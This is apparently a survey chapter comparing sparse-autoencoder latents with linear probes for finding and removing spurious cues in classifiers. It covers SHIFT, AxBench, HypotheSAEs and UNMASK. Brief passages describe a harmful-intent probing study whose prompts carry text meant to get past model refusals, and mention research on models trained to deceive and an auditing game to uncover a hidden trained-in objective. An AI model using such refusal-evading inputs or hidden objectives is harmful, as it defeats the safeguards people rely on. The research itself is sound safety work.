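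The test set must also be large enough to distinguish the methods. With 642 examples in the worst group and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so a single run can't reliably separate methods that differ by a point or two. Testing all the methods on the same examples and repeating the experiment with different training samples would make such small differences easier to detect.

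The most informative comparison would be between SHIFT with no labels and DFR with 20. If DFR matched SHIFT, an SAE would be worth using only for people who can't find even a few exceptions to label. If SHIFT still clearly outperformed DFR when DFR had 100 labels, the judges' reading of the latents would be providing information that otherwise takes a lot of labelling to get.

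## Sparse autoencoder latents against plain linear probes

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned the cue. A probe that reads only a few SAE latents might be less likely to learn the cue in the first place. Two studies tested this idea in 2025, and in both, ordinary linear probes on the raw activations did better. The studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in a 2025 post why they had expected the opposite. A probe can pick up noise (accidents of the particular training examples), spurious correlations (which hold throughout the training distribution but not outside it), or the true signal (which holds in both). With enough data, noise stops mattering, so accuracy on a new distribution depends on how far the probe relies on the true signal. If the concept is a simple combination of a few ideas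 that have their own latents, a probe limited to a few latents should find those and have little capacity left for anything else.

This argument works best for faint cues. Suppose a hundred independent cues each separate the two classes by 0.2 standard deviations. A *dense* probe, which has a weight for every coordinate of the activation, can combine them to separate the classes by $0.2\sqrt{100} = 2$ standard deviations. A probe limited to ten of the cues gets only $0.2\sqrt{10} \approx 0.63$. But limiting the number of latents doesn't stop a probe from using one strong cue that has its own latent, such as the word "she" in the biographies.

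### How to build a sparse probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, take the language model's activation at the last token of a text, because by then the model has read everything before it. The SAE's encoder turns this activation into latent strengths. For each latent $i$, they compare its average strength on training texts with label 1 and label 0:

$$d_i = \left|\, \bar f_i^{\,(1)} - \bar f_i^{\,(0)} \right|.$$

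They keep the set $I$ of the $k$ latents with the largest differences and fit a logistic regression to those alone, with an L1 penalty on the weights $\beta_i$. The result is a *k-sparse SAE probe*, with the score

$$s(x) = \sum_{i \in I} \beta_i f_i(x) + c.$$

Joseph and colleagues selected CLIP latents in much the same way, but with cue labels instead of task labels. On an ambiguous set, where the choice of labels makes no difference, the rule can't separate a latent for "nurse" from a latent for "she".

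The rule also favours latents with large strengths. A latent that averages 10 on one class and 9 on the other ranks above a latent that averages 0.5 and 0, even if the first varies so much that it hardly separates the classes and the second separates them perfectly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out this weakness in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* and add that, in the experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues, correcting for scale helped when $k$ was below 32 but was unnecessary for larger $k$.

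A linear probe on latents could beat one on activations, even though the latents are computed from the activation and can't contain information that it lacks. The encoder sets weak latents to zero, which makes it nonlinear, so a linear probe on latents can compute things that a linear probe on activations can't. In the earlier example, a coordinate is zero without the cue and $+1$ or $-1$ with it. A linear probe could detect that cue from two latents, one for each sign.

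### The toolkit test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with two classes each. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines, addresses in Manhattan, happy tweets and sentences that logically follow from others. They ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the central ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the SAE probes they used only logistic regression, with $k$ set to 16 or 128 and SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. They chose these SAEs after comparing average test scores across all the datasets, which gives the SAE probes a slight advantage.

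With so many datasets and probes, some SAE probe will get the highest test score on some dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether SAE probes would help someone who must choose a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They did this once with only the five baselines and once with the SAE probes added. Adding a method can lower the test AUROC, because a method that scores well on the validation data by luck may displace a better one.

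| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | Selected on 14 of 113 datasets; slightly lower average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
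| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | Test texts altered in 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Worse on average |

In the harder conditions, an SAE probe did best on the validation data for up to 40 datasets, so the lack of improvement isn't because SAE probes were never chosen. Smith and colleagues interpret the results a little more generously, suggesting that SAE probes may have an advantage when many labels are wrong or data are very scarce.

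The last row of the table is the most relevant to spurious cues, but it is also the smallest test. The researchers translated the texts in three of the eight datasets, and in three others they altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The remaining two came from an existing collection of difficult test sets for grammar and logical entailment. A translated test set shows whether a probe works on unfamiliar inputs but, unlike the balanced biographies, doesn't contain a known cue deliberately separated from the label.

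### A gain that depended on a weak baseline

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting text about a biological topic. They trained the SAE probes on each latent's maximum strength over all the tokens in a text, and the ordinary ones on each activation coordinate's maximum over the same tokens.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that this baseline was too weak. A latent's maximum has a clear meaning, namely the strongest sign of some concept anywhere in the text. The coordinates of an activation usually have no such meaning, so their maxima are a poor summary. A better way to use the whole text is to learn which tokens matter. If $X$ is the matrix with one activation per row, their *attention probe* computes

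$$\operatorname{softmax}(Xq) \cdot (Xv),$$

where the learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets and $v$ is an ordinary probe direction.

SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking maxima over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but adding the attention probe to the baselines lowered it to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, but the paper describes a sample of 60, so the exact rates are uncertain. If the total was 46, the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% came from only five datasets.

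Kantamneni and colleagues also used Gemma-2-2B to compare eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues chose a single safety-relevant task, recognising when a user's prompt asks for help in causing harm. A prompt counted as harmful even if the model had been tricked into complying. They took harmful and harmless prompts from public datasets and made both harder to recognise. Some harmful prompts carried extra text meant to get past a model's refusals, while some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocuous, such as a word count.

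The training set had 4,046 prompts and the validation set had 1,014. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with kinds of disguise absent from training. The researchers probed layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They tried both a fixed position at the end of the user's message and the maximum over all tokens.

The dense linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, sparse probes were nearly perfect on new prompts from the training distribution but did clearly worse on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

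The SAEs might have failed because they had not been trained on the right kind of text. The public SAEs for this model had been trained on ordinary web text formatted as a user's message, without any of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs on real chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. The two approaches worked about equally well, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some latents so that they could learn new concepts.

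To separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of the SAE's errors, the researchers also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe can use every latent, so any drop in performance comes from what the SAE leaves out.

| AUROC lost by probing the reconstruction | Training prompts | New prompts, same distribution | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
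| Original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The loss in AUROC is negligible on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar ones, AUROC falls by 0.048, from 0.999 to about 0.95, so the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs instead of 0.1%. Someone who tested only on the training distribution would wrongly conclude that the reconstruction had kept everything important.

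The experiment provides limited evidence about spurious cues for two reasons. The dense probe was nearly perfect, so a sparse probe could at best have matched it. Also, SAE latents had helped the researchers notice several formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which they removed before training. A dense probe trained on the uncleaned data might have learned those differences and generalised less well.

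The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority and turn to other topics, including models deliberately trained to deceive. They described the probing results as disheartening but not enough to justify the decision by themselves. They also cited the known defects of SAEs and failures on other tasks, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They expected SAEs to remain helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

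### AxBench and the latents' labels

A sparse probe still uses labelled examples to choose and weight its latents. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested looking up a latent by its description. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept was the published description of an SAE latent, so each was supposed to have a matching latent. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept. The test also included difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

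The supervised methods had 144 labelled examples per concept. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four layers.

| Method | Labelled examples used for | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | Finding the direction | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Finding the direction | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | Nothing | 0.929 |
| SAE latent with the best training score | Choosing the latent | 0.917 |
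| Word counts | Fitting a classifier | 0.914 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | Nothing | 0.695 |

Choosing the latent with labelled examples closes 0.222 of the 0.247 gap between the last row and the first. Most of the failure therefore comes from the descriptions, and Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic method that produced them. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

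Poor descriptions should matter less for SHIFT, because its judges also look at the passages that activate a latent. An automatic judge that saw only the descriptions could not check them against those passages.

Even the best latent barely beats word counts. The language model that wrote the texts may have used telltale words, which would make this dataset unusually easy to classify by word counts. Still, the result resembles the success of word deletion on the biographies.

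*AxBench* also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers express a concept. Steering is closer to cue removal than detection is, because steering and removal both require a direction that affects what the model does. On a scale from 0 to 2, SAE latents averaged 0.165, linear probes 0.098, the difference between class averages 0.239, and prompting the model to express the concept 0.894. The linear probe steered worse than the latents, although it detected concepts far better. The difference between class averages beat the latents on both tasks, and it is also the direction that LEACE removes for a cue with two values.

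Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs. They labelled latents from data rather than automatic descriptions, matching the texts that activate each latent to the topic tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Latents labelled this way steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but less well overall than prompting. The comparison favours the SAE in one respect, because their method discards latents with a low predicted effect on the output and keeps the 50 best matches, whereas *AxBench* required a latent for every concept on its list. Their result concerns steering, so it does not change the detection scores.

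### What the SAE leaves out

The reconstruction experiment by Smith and colleagues shows that some of the gap comes from SAE error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that the usual measure of that error can be badly misleading. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, so most of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reproduces everything else poorly.

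Let $w_1$ be the share of the variance along that direction. The unexplained share of the total variance, $U$, is a weighted average of the unexplained shares along the direction and outside it:

$$U = w_1 U_{\text{along}} + (1 - w_1)\, U_{\text{outside}}.$$

If the SAE reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly, the first term disappears and $U_{\text{outside}} \approx U/(1-w_1)$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, where most of a text's content presumably lies.

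The effect is much weaker in Gemma-2-9B, the model that both probing studies used. At a middle layer, $w_1$ is 0.70, so the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about 3.3 times the reported share. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. This lowered the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. Handling these extreme values better is therefore unlikely to close the gap by itself.

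### Missing and misdirected latents

A concept may also lack a latent, in which case a sparse probe has to approximate its direction with other latents. Which latents an SAE learns depends partly on chance. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same data with different random seeds and counted a latent as shared if another run had a latent with a similar direction. Depending on the model, only 44% to 68% of latents were shared, even after they had dealt with the dominant direction. A user may therefore find a clean latent for a concept in one SAE and none in another trained the same way.

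*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the dictionary matters, using artificial activations for which the correct answer is known. Each activation mixes a few concepts from a large set that has more concepts than the activation has dimensions. The task is to detect one concept. The training data leave out certain combinations of concepts, and the test data consist of those combinations. For example, if the first concept never appears with the third in training, a probe can learn the shortcut of predicting the first from the absence of the third.

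When the researchers used the true dictionary and solved for the active concepts separately for each input, a classifier reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With up to 500 concepts, a classifier using a dictionary learned by a classical method reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. Sparse probes therefore work in principle if the dictionary is good enough.

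SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with the slower method that solves for each input's latents separately, which didn't help because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. The classical method also failed when there were many concepts, so nobody has yet shown how to learn a good enough dictionary at a realistic scale.

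They also compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks with real language models, including occupations from the biographies:

| Test accuracy (%) | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE latents | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Classical dictionary, solved for each input | 92.38 | 95.79 |

This 2026 result agrees with those of 2025. The SAE latents tie with the linear probe on the small model and trail it by one point on the larger one, where they do worse on seven of the eight tasks. The classical dictionary beats the linear probe by 0.17 points on both models, a small gain given that it requires solving an optimisation problem for every input. These tests use the same distribution for training and testing, so they can't show whether the classical dictionary protects a probe from shortcuts in a real model as it did on artificial data.

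### Concepts split across latents

A concept can also be present in the dictionary but spread over many latents. In feature splitting, described earlier with the SAE benchmarks, several narrow latents replace a broad one. In *absorption*, a related defect, the broad latent exists but stays off in certain cases because a more specific latent represents the concept instead. For example, a latent for sport might be active for tennis and rowing but not for basketball, which has its own latent.

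Pressure towards sparsity produces absorption. Suppose a text about basketball has the activation $u + s$, where $u$ is the direction for sport, $s$ is the direction for basketball in particular, and the two are orthogonal unit vectors. With separate latents for $u$ and $s$, the SAE needs two active latents with a summed strength of 2. With one latent along $(u+s)/\sqrt{2}$, it needs only that latent, at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so a penalty on the number of active latents or on their summed strength favours the second solution, in which the sport latent stays off.

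This would explain why sparse probes can do well on familiar data and badly on new data. A probe with 20 latents can use a separate narrow latent for each kind of example in its training set. A new kind of example activates a different narrow latent, which the probe doesn't use. A dense probe can use the shared direction $u$ for every kind of example.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that behaved similarly. It recognised texts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because it responds to the English phrase but not to the French one. A person reading the latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", would have had no reason to reject it.

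Smith and colleagues list two further possible problems that better SAE training might not fix. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, since it depends on what the people who labelled the data considered harmful. And a good SAE should have latents for spurious cues as well as for the true signal, so making a probe sparse doesn't favour the signal over the cues. On the biographies, for instance, a person had to use their own judgement to remove the gender latents, because sparsity didn't remove them.

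### Was it a fair test?

Both probing studies used a single layer. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may put sparse probes at a disadvantage if a concept's cleanest latent is in another layer. Tyagi and Heimersheim list the single layer as a limitation of their experiments, since nobody knows in advance which layer represents a concept best. A fairer toolkit test would let each method choose its layer on the validation data. However, the choice of layer probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In *AxBench*, the SAE latent chosen with labels scored between 0.907 and 0.924 on all four layers, and the linear probe scored higher on each.

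Marks, who co-wrote the SHIFT paper, objected to the hypothesis itself in a comment on the DeepMind post. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with an understandable latent for everything in the activation, might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. The experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect this. He thought a fair test of interpretability would let a person choose which latents the probe may use, based on their understanding of them.

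A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs ought to be useful for detecting harmful intent. They said a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The results are good evidence that current SAEs miss or distort some concepts, but weak evidence about what a person can do with the concepts they do capture.

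Kantamneni and colleagues had already run a small version of the test that Marks preferred. They took three tasks on which sparse probes had performed poorly on altered texts and described the eight most important latents for each. OpenAI's o1 language model ranked these latents by relevance to the task, with instructions to put those that would fail on the altered texts near the bottom. Keeping only the top-ranked latent instead of all eight raised the AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. For the third task, recognising politicians, they report an increase of 0.077 but conclude that all eight latents are needed, so they presumably mean a decrease.

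The judge had more information than a SHIFT user would, because the researchers told it how the test texts would differ. Even so, the gains were much smaller than the losses the altered texts had caused. Removing irrelevant latents can't help when the relevant ones are too narrow, as the "living room" latent was. The biographies were easier because a latent for "nurse" works equally well for men and women.

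Marks also distinguished classifying a known concept from removing a cue when no labelled data separate it from the task. A linear probe is the obvious tool for classifying harmful intent when labels for it exist. When no labels isolate the cue, the only methods Marks knew of that could work were SHIFT and concept bottlenecks. He considered removing a cue without such labels a more important problem than discovering cues that nobody suspected. Another commenter doubted that such labels would often be unavailable, since anyone willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could put the same work into collecting examples.

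Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from very few positive examples. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the available negatives instead of an equal number raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Having a language model write one or two extra positives for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. But when it wrote 10 or 20 for each real one, the probes did worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated text. That style is itself a spurious cue, so generating examples to break one unwanted correlation can easily introduce another.

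## What the list of hypotheses adds and what it costs

Someone has to suspect that gender is the cue before they can train a probe for it or collect biographies of female professors. If the cue and the task label always agree, the classifier's scores give no reason to suspect it. The best reason to use an SAE is that a list of its latents might include "female-related words" before anyone has thought of gender.

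### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Position* to reconcile the good and bad results on SAEs. SAEs have lost to simpler methods on tasks such as probing, steering and unlearning, where the user names a concept and then acts on it. In discovery, the user names a criterion, such as "predicts the label", and wants to know which concepts meet it. These concepts can be familiar, and are unknown only because the user couldn't have named them in advance.

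Flawed latents also cause fewer problems in discovery than in ablation. Once a latent has suggested a concept, a person or a language model can label the data for that concept directly and test whether it predicts the target, without using the latent again. Suppose a latent is active in only 60% of the biographies that contain female pronouns. Direct labelling will find the pronouns in all of them, but ablating the latent changes nothing in the other 40%.

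SHIFT, however, uses the same latents to discover the cue and to remove it, so the argument covers only one of these two steps. A user could instead get the cue's name from the list and remove the cue another way, such as by deleting words. LEACE and DFR would still need disambiguating data.

### Hypotheses about clicks, ratings and parties

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the evidence for discovery. Its five authors also wrote the position paper. Their method, HypotheSAEs, takes texts with a target variable, such as headlines with click rates, and returns descriptions of what predicts the target.

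An embedding model turns each text into a single vector, and the researchers train a small SAE with around a thousand latents on these vectors. They then predict the target from the latents with an L1-penalised regression, adjusting the penalty until the desired number of latents have non-zero weights. For each selected latent, GPT-4o compares texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and proposes three descriptions. A cheaper model applies each description to 200 texts, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the latent's behaviour.

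Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on how much predictive power a description can lose. Let $Z$ say whether the latent is active and $\hat Z$ whether the text fits the description, and let the target $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. Define the separation $S(Z) = |\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]|$, and likewise for $\hat Z$. Then

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\, \text{recall})}{\min\{P(Z=0),\, P(\hat Z=0)\}}.$$

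A description that matches a predictive latent closely enough must therefore be predictive too, but in practice the match has to be very close. For a latent that is active in 10% of texts, precision and recall of 0.8 give a bound of $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.22$. The significant hypotheses about headlines had separations of 0.09 to 0.26, so at that level the theorem would guarantee nothing for most of them. Testing the descriptions on new data is much more informative.

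Movva and colleagues did this for three questions: which of two headlines gets more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gives, and which party a congressional speaker belongs to. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per question. GPT-4o-mini labelled held-out texts for every hypothesis, and a regression on all 20 sets of labels showed which hypotheses predicted the target independently of the others. HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, compared with 20 to 24 for the three alternatives.

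This count favours lists of distinct concepts, which someone looking for an unsuspected cue needs. One hypothesis was that headlines about a woman's personal journey get more clicks. A classifier trained on clicks to recognise good headlines might learn this topic as a spurious cue. But the researchers did not plant a cue and check whether a classifier had learned it, so the experiment tests whether the method can find patterns in the data, not whether it can find cues that a model has learned.

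*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method by adding variables the researcher already knows about to the regression that selects the latents. This could help find a second cue, because a user who has found one can enter it and see what else predicts the label. It can't work on an ambiguous set, where the first cue already predicts the label perfectly and leaves nothing for other latents to explain.

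### Unexpected correlations in training data

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to a test of cue discovery. They passed documents through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which latents of a public SAE were active anywhere in each document. They then looked for pairs of latents that occur together far more often than chance, measured by

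$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}.$$

The score is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that only appear together, however rare they are. If two latents are active in the same ten documents out of a thousand and nowhere else, their score is $\log 100 / \log 100 = 1$. To skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers kept only pairs whose descriptions are largely unrelated.

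The researchers added ten documents with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the correlations. A language model that was given all thousand documents and asked for up to ten correlations found the planted ones when the documents were in some orders and missed them in others.

A naturally occurring example came from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts occurred together with a latent for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language model that read the data did not identify this pattern. Jiang and colleagues tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase and also used it in answers to some programming questions, mainly those with several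 parts and a named character.

This is good evidence that an SAE can reveal a cue its users didn't suspect, although the people who made the dataset could have known about it, because they had prompted the model that generated the data to include the sentence. Finding it also took some work, because the 61,521 labelled latents form about 1.9 billion pairs, and a person has to read the texts behind the top-ranked pairs to see which correlations matter.

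### Reading what a probe responds to

Kantamneni and colleagues also found a cue with an SAE, then discovered that they could have found it without one. One of their 113 datasets contains texts labelled as written by a person or by ChatGPT. A single latent distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. This worked because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, which the researchers saw by checking the last character of each text.

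They then applied the ordinary logistic regression for the same task to 2.8 million tokens of general text. It gave its highest scores to punctuation, so anyone reading those tokens could have reached the same conclusion. The researchers already knew what to look for by then, but a list of full stops would probably have been clear enough without that knowledge.

A logistic regression gives only one ranking of tokens, though, and that ranking can mix several cues. In the biographies, gendered and medical words would presumably both appear near the top. A reader would still notice "she" but might miss a weaker third cue that an SAE would list separately. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and also a practical one, which is that sites such as Neuronpedia already have examples and descriptions for the latents.

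Their other case concerns wrong labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and often the label was wrong. Logistic regression exposed many of the same errors. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels to be wrong, compared with the 13% disagreement found when native speakers had checked the dataset.

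Here the single SAE latent was still more accurate than logistic regression on sentences whose original labels the vote had overturned, even though both were trained on the faulty labels. The faulty labels probably affected the latent less because training could adjust only its weight and a threshold.

### Asking a language model to read the data

Jiang and colleagues gave the language model that missed Tulu-3's "hope" a difficult task. They used mostly Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, and gave it a thousand documents at a time with no statistical follow-up. *UNMASK* instead shows a language model small batches of training examples without their labels and has it propose surface patterns that might be shortcuts. The model writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so the researchers can test every proposal on the full dataset. They can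 then discard those that don't predict a label, or that fail to do so again on held-out examples.

Their largest gain was on CivilComments, a collection of online comments where the task is to detect toxicity and the cue is the mention of a demographic group. Of the ten patterns that survived, six contained names of such groups and together covered six of the eight in the official labels. The two missing ones were "male" and "female". The patterns then served as group labels for DFR:

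| Source of the groups for DFR on CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0 |
| Ten single words most associated with a label | 64.8 |
| A language model's proposals, unfiltered | 65.1 |
| Single words that pass the statistical tests | 68.2 |
| A language model's proposals that pass the tests | 71.8 |

Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% with groups labelled by hand. The statistical tests account for much of the improvement, which suggests that a language model can find more than it did with Jiang and colleagues' single prompt. The ranking also depends on the debiasing method. With a different one, the groups from single words did better than those from the language model, 69.3% against 66.0%.

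*UNMASK* checks whether the classifier uses a pattern by having a language model rewrite texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, then measuring how the classifier's prediction changes. On MultiNLI, a natural language inference task, BERT used nine of the ten patterns that passed the tests, but RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative, used only six. HypotheSAEs also needs this check, but SHIFT doesn't, because it ranks latents by their effect on the classifier from the start.

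Changing "she" to "he" in a nurse's biography also produces an example of a male nurse, which an ambiguous set lacks. In an audit of 100 rewrites from *UNMASK*, 94 kept the correct label. So for a text classifier, a user who can name the cue can often create disambiguating data, though the generated text may have a recognisable style of its own. Scanner artefacts in medical images are harder to change in this way.

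*UNMASK* can't find cues that are hard to express as a short rule, such as topic or tone. SAE latents can represent these cues, but a language model can also describe them in words, so the limitation comes from using code. Jiang and colleagues tested SAEs without this kind of systematic reading, and *UNMASK* includes no SAE. An informative comparison would run SAEs and *UNMASK* on the same data, with the same statistical tests and budget.

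Some methods also have the language model read errors. HypoGeniC, an alternative to HypotheSAEs, proposes new hypotheses from the examples that its current ones predict incorrectly. On an ambiguous set, a hypothesis about gender predicts every label correctly, so there are no errors to generate new hypotheses from.

Semantic search, which retrieves documents by meaning, is simpler still. Marks reports that it was a good baseline in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which investigators tried to uncover an objective that researchers had trained into a language model. An investigator with access to the training data could use semantic search to look for suspicious documents without examining the model's activations.

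### What Marks concludes from good baselines

When a simple method matches an SAE, Marks concludes that the task was less impressive than it seemed, so the SAE's success is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful. He also concludes that interpretability beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than he had thought, which makes the whole field less important.

The weight each conclusion deserves depends on the baseline. Semantic search doesn't look inside the model, so Marks counts its success almost entirely as evidence against interpretability in general. Reading which tokens activate a probe is arguably interpretability too, so the punctuation example is mostly a reason to credit probes instead of SAEs. Marks counts a probe as an ordinary baseline if it is only used to classify and no one examines its direction.

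Marks's case for SHIFT does not depend on discovery. He estimates that perhaps 35% of the expected value of interpretability lies in finding problems nobody anticipated, and says he isn't sure that it helps to discover spurious correlations at all. One of the DeepMind researchers, by contrast, argued that most of the good applications of SAEs are in discovery.

Sparse autoencoders can help discover a spurious cue even when their latents are inaccurate, but probes, search and language models are alternatives that need few resources. There are few alternatives for removing a cue without disambiguating data, but removal requires latents that respond in every relevant case and have the right direction. The probing results suggest that current latents often don't meet these requirements.

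Another participant in the discussion compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can suggest patterns without revealing a model's true concepts. He was unsure whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to the model and no large initial expense. He still considered interpretability worth pursuing, because methods without model access may stop being enough as models change.

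### How reliable is the list?

The list shows a person only a tiny fraction of the latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 425,984 latents in a set of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, about 16,000 for each of the 26 layers. Between 10,700 and 31,100 of them received a non-zero attribution score on a single example. SHIFT used a different set of latents for the same model, and its threshold reduced that set to 46.

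A threshold can hide a cue that the SAE has split across several latents. If a single latent carries the cue and ablating it raises the loss by 0.5, it passes a threshold of 0.1. If ten narrow latents share the same effect equally, each scores about 0.05 and none appears on the list. Labelling the data directly, as Peng and colleagues recommend, exposes false entries on the list but can't restore missing ones.

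People and language models usually describe a latent from the passages that activate it most strongly, so the description may not fit its weaker activations. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, one latent identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUROC of 0.78, but its description was about strings of numbers. A judge might reject this latent as irrelevant or suspect a formatting cue, and couldn't tell from the description which was right. HypotheSAEs reduces the problem by testing each description on texts from both ends of the latent's activation range.

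A cue can also be absent from the dictionary and survive in the SAE error. When the SAE and the probe sit at the same layer, a user can measure how much of the classifier the list leaves unexplained. Let $\Delta$ stand for the difference between the averages of the two classes. Then

$$\Delta(w \cdot x) = \sum_i (w \cdot v_i)\,\Delta \bar f_i + w \cdot \Delta \bar\epsilon.$$

If the last term supplies 30% of the difference in scores, even a person who understood every latent couldn't explain that 30%. The calculation needs only task labels, so it works on an ambiguous set, but it doesn't show whether the unexplained part comes from the cue or the task.

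The automatic judge in SCR agreed only moderately with human ratings, even on whether a latent relates to gender. Relevance is harder to judge because it depends on what the classifier is for. A latent for "hospital" is a fair clue to nursing but would be a spurious one in a classifier meant to judge professional skill. Two careful people can therefore end up with different lists, and without a balanced set they have no score to decide between them.

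### The price of a list

For small text datasets, money is hardly an obstacle. Movva and colleagues published the costs of generating 20 hypotheses about the congressional speeches, at the prices of January 2025:

| Method | Minutes | Language-model cost | Significant hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 18.1 | $1.29 | 15 |
| HypotheSAEs, descriptions not tested | 7.9 | $0.15 | Not listed |
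| BERTopic (clusters of similar texts) | 3.0 | $0.19 | 10 |
| HypoGeniC | 575.4 | $11.02 | 5 |
| NLParam (a language model labels a trained network's neurons) | 904.9 | $69.92 | 8 |

The times include training the SAE on one graphics card. HypotheSAEs used 114,000 speeches. HypoGeniC and NLParam used 20,000 because they send every training example to a language model. BERTopic costs the least per significant hypothesis, about 2 cents compared with 9 for HypotheSAEs, so clustering is a sensible first step for anyone who doesn't need the longer list.

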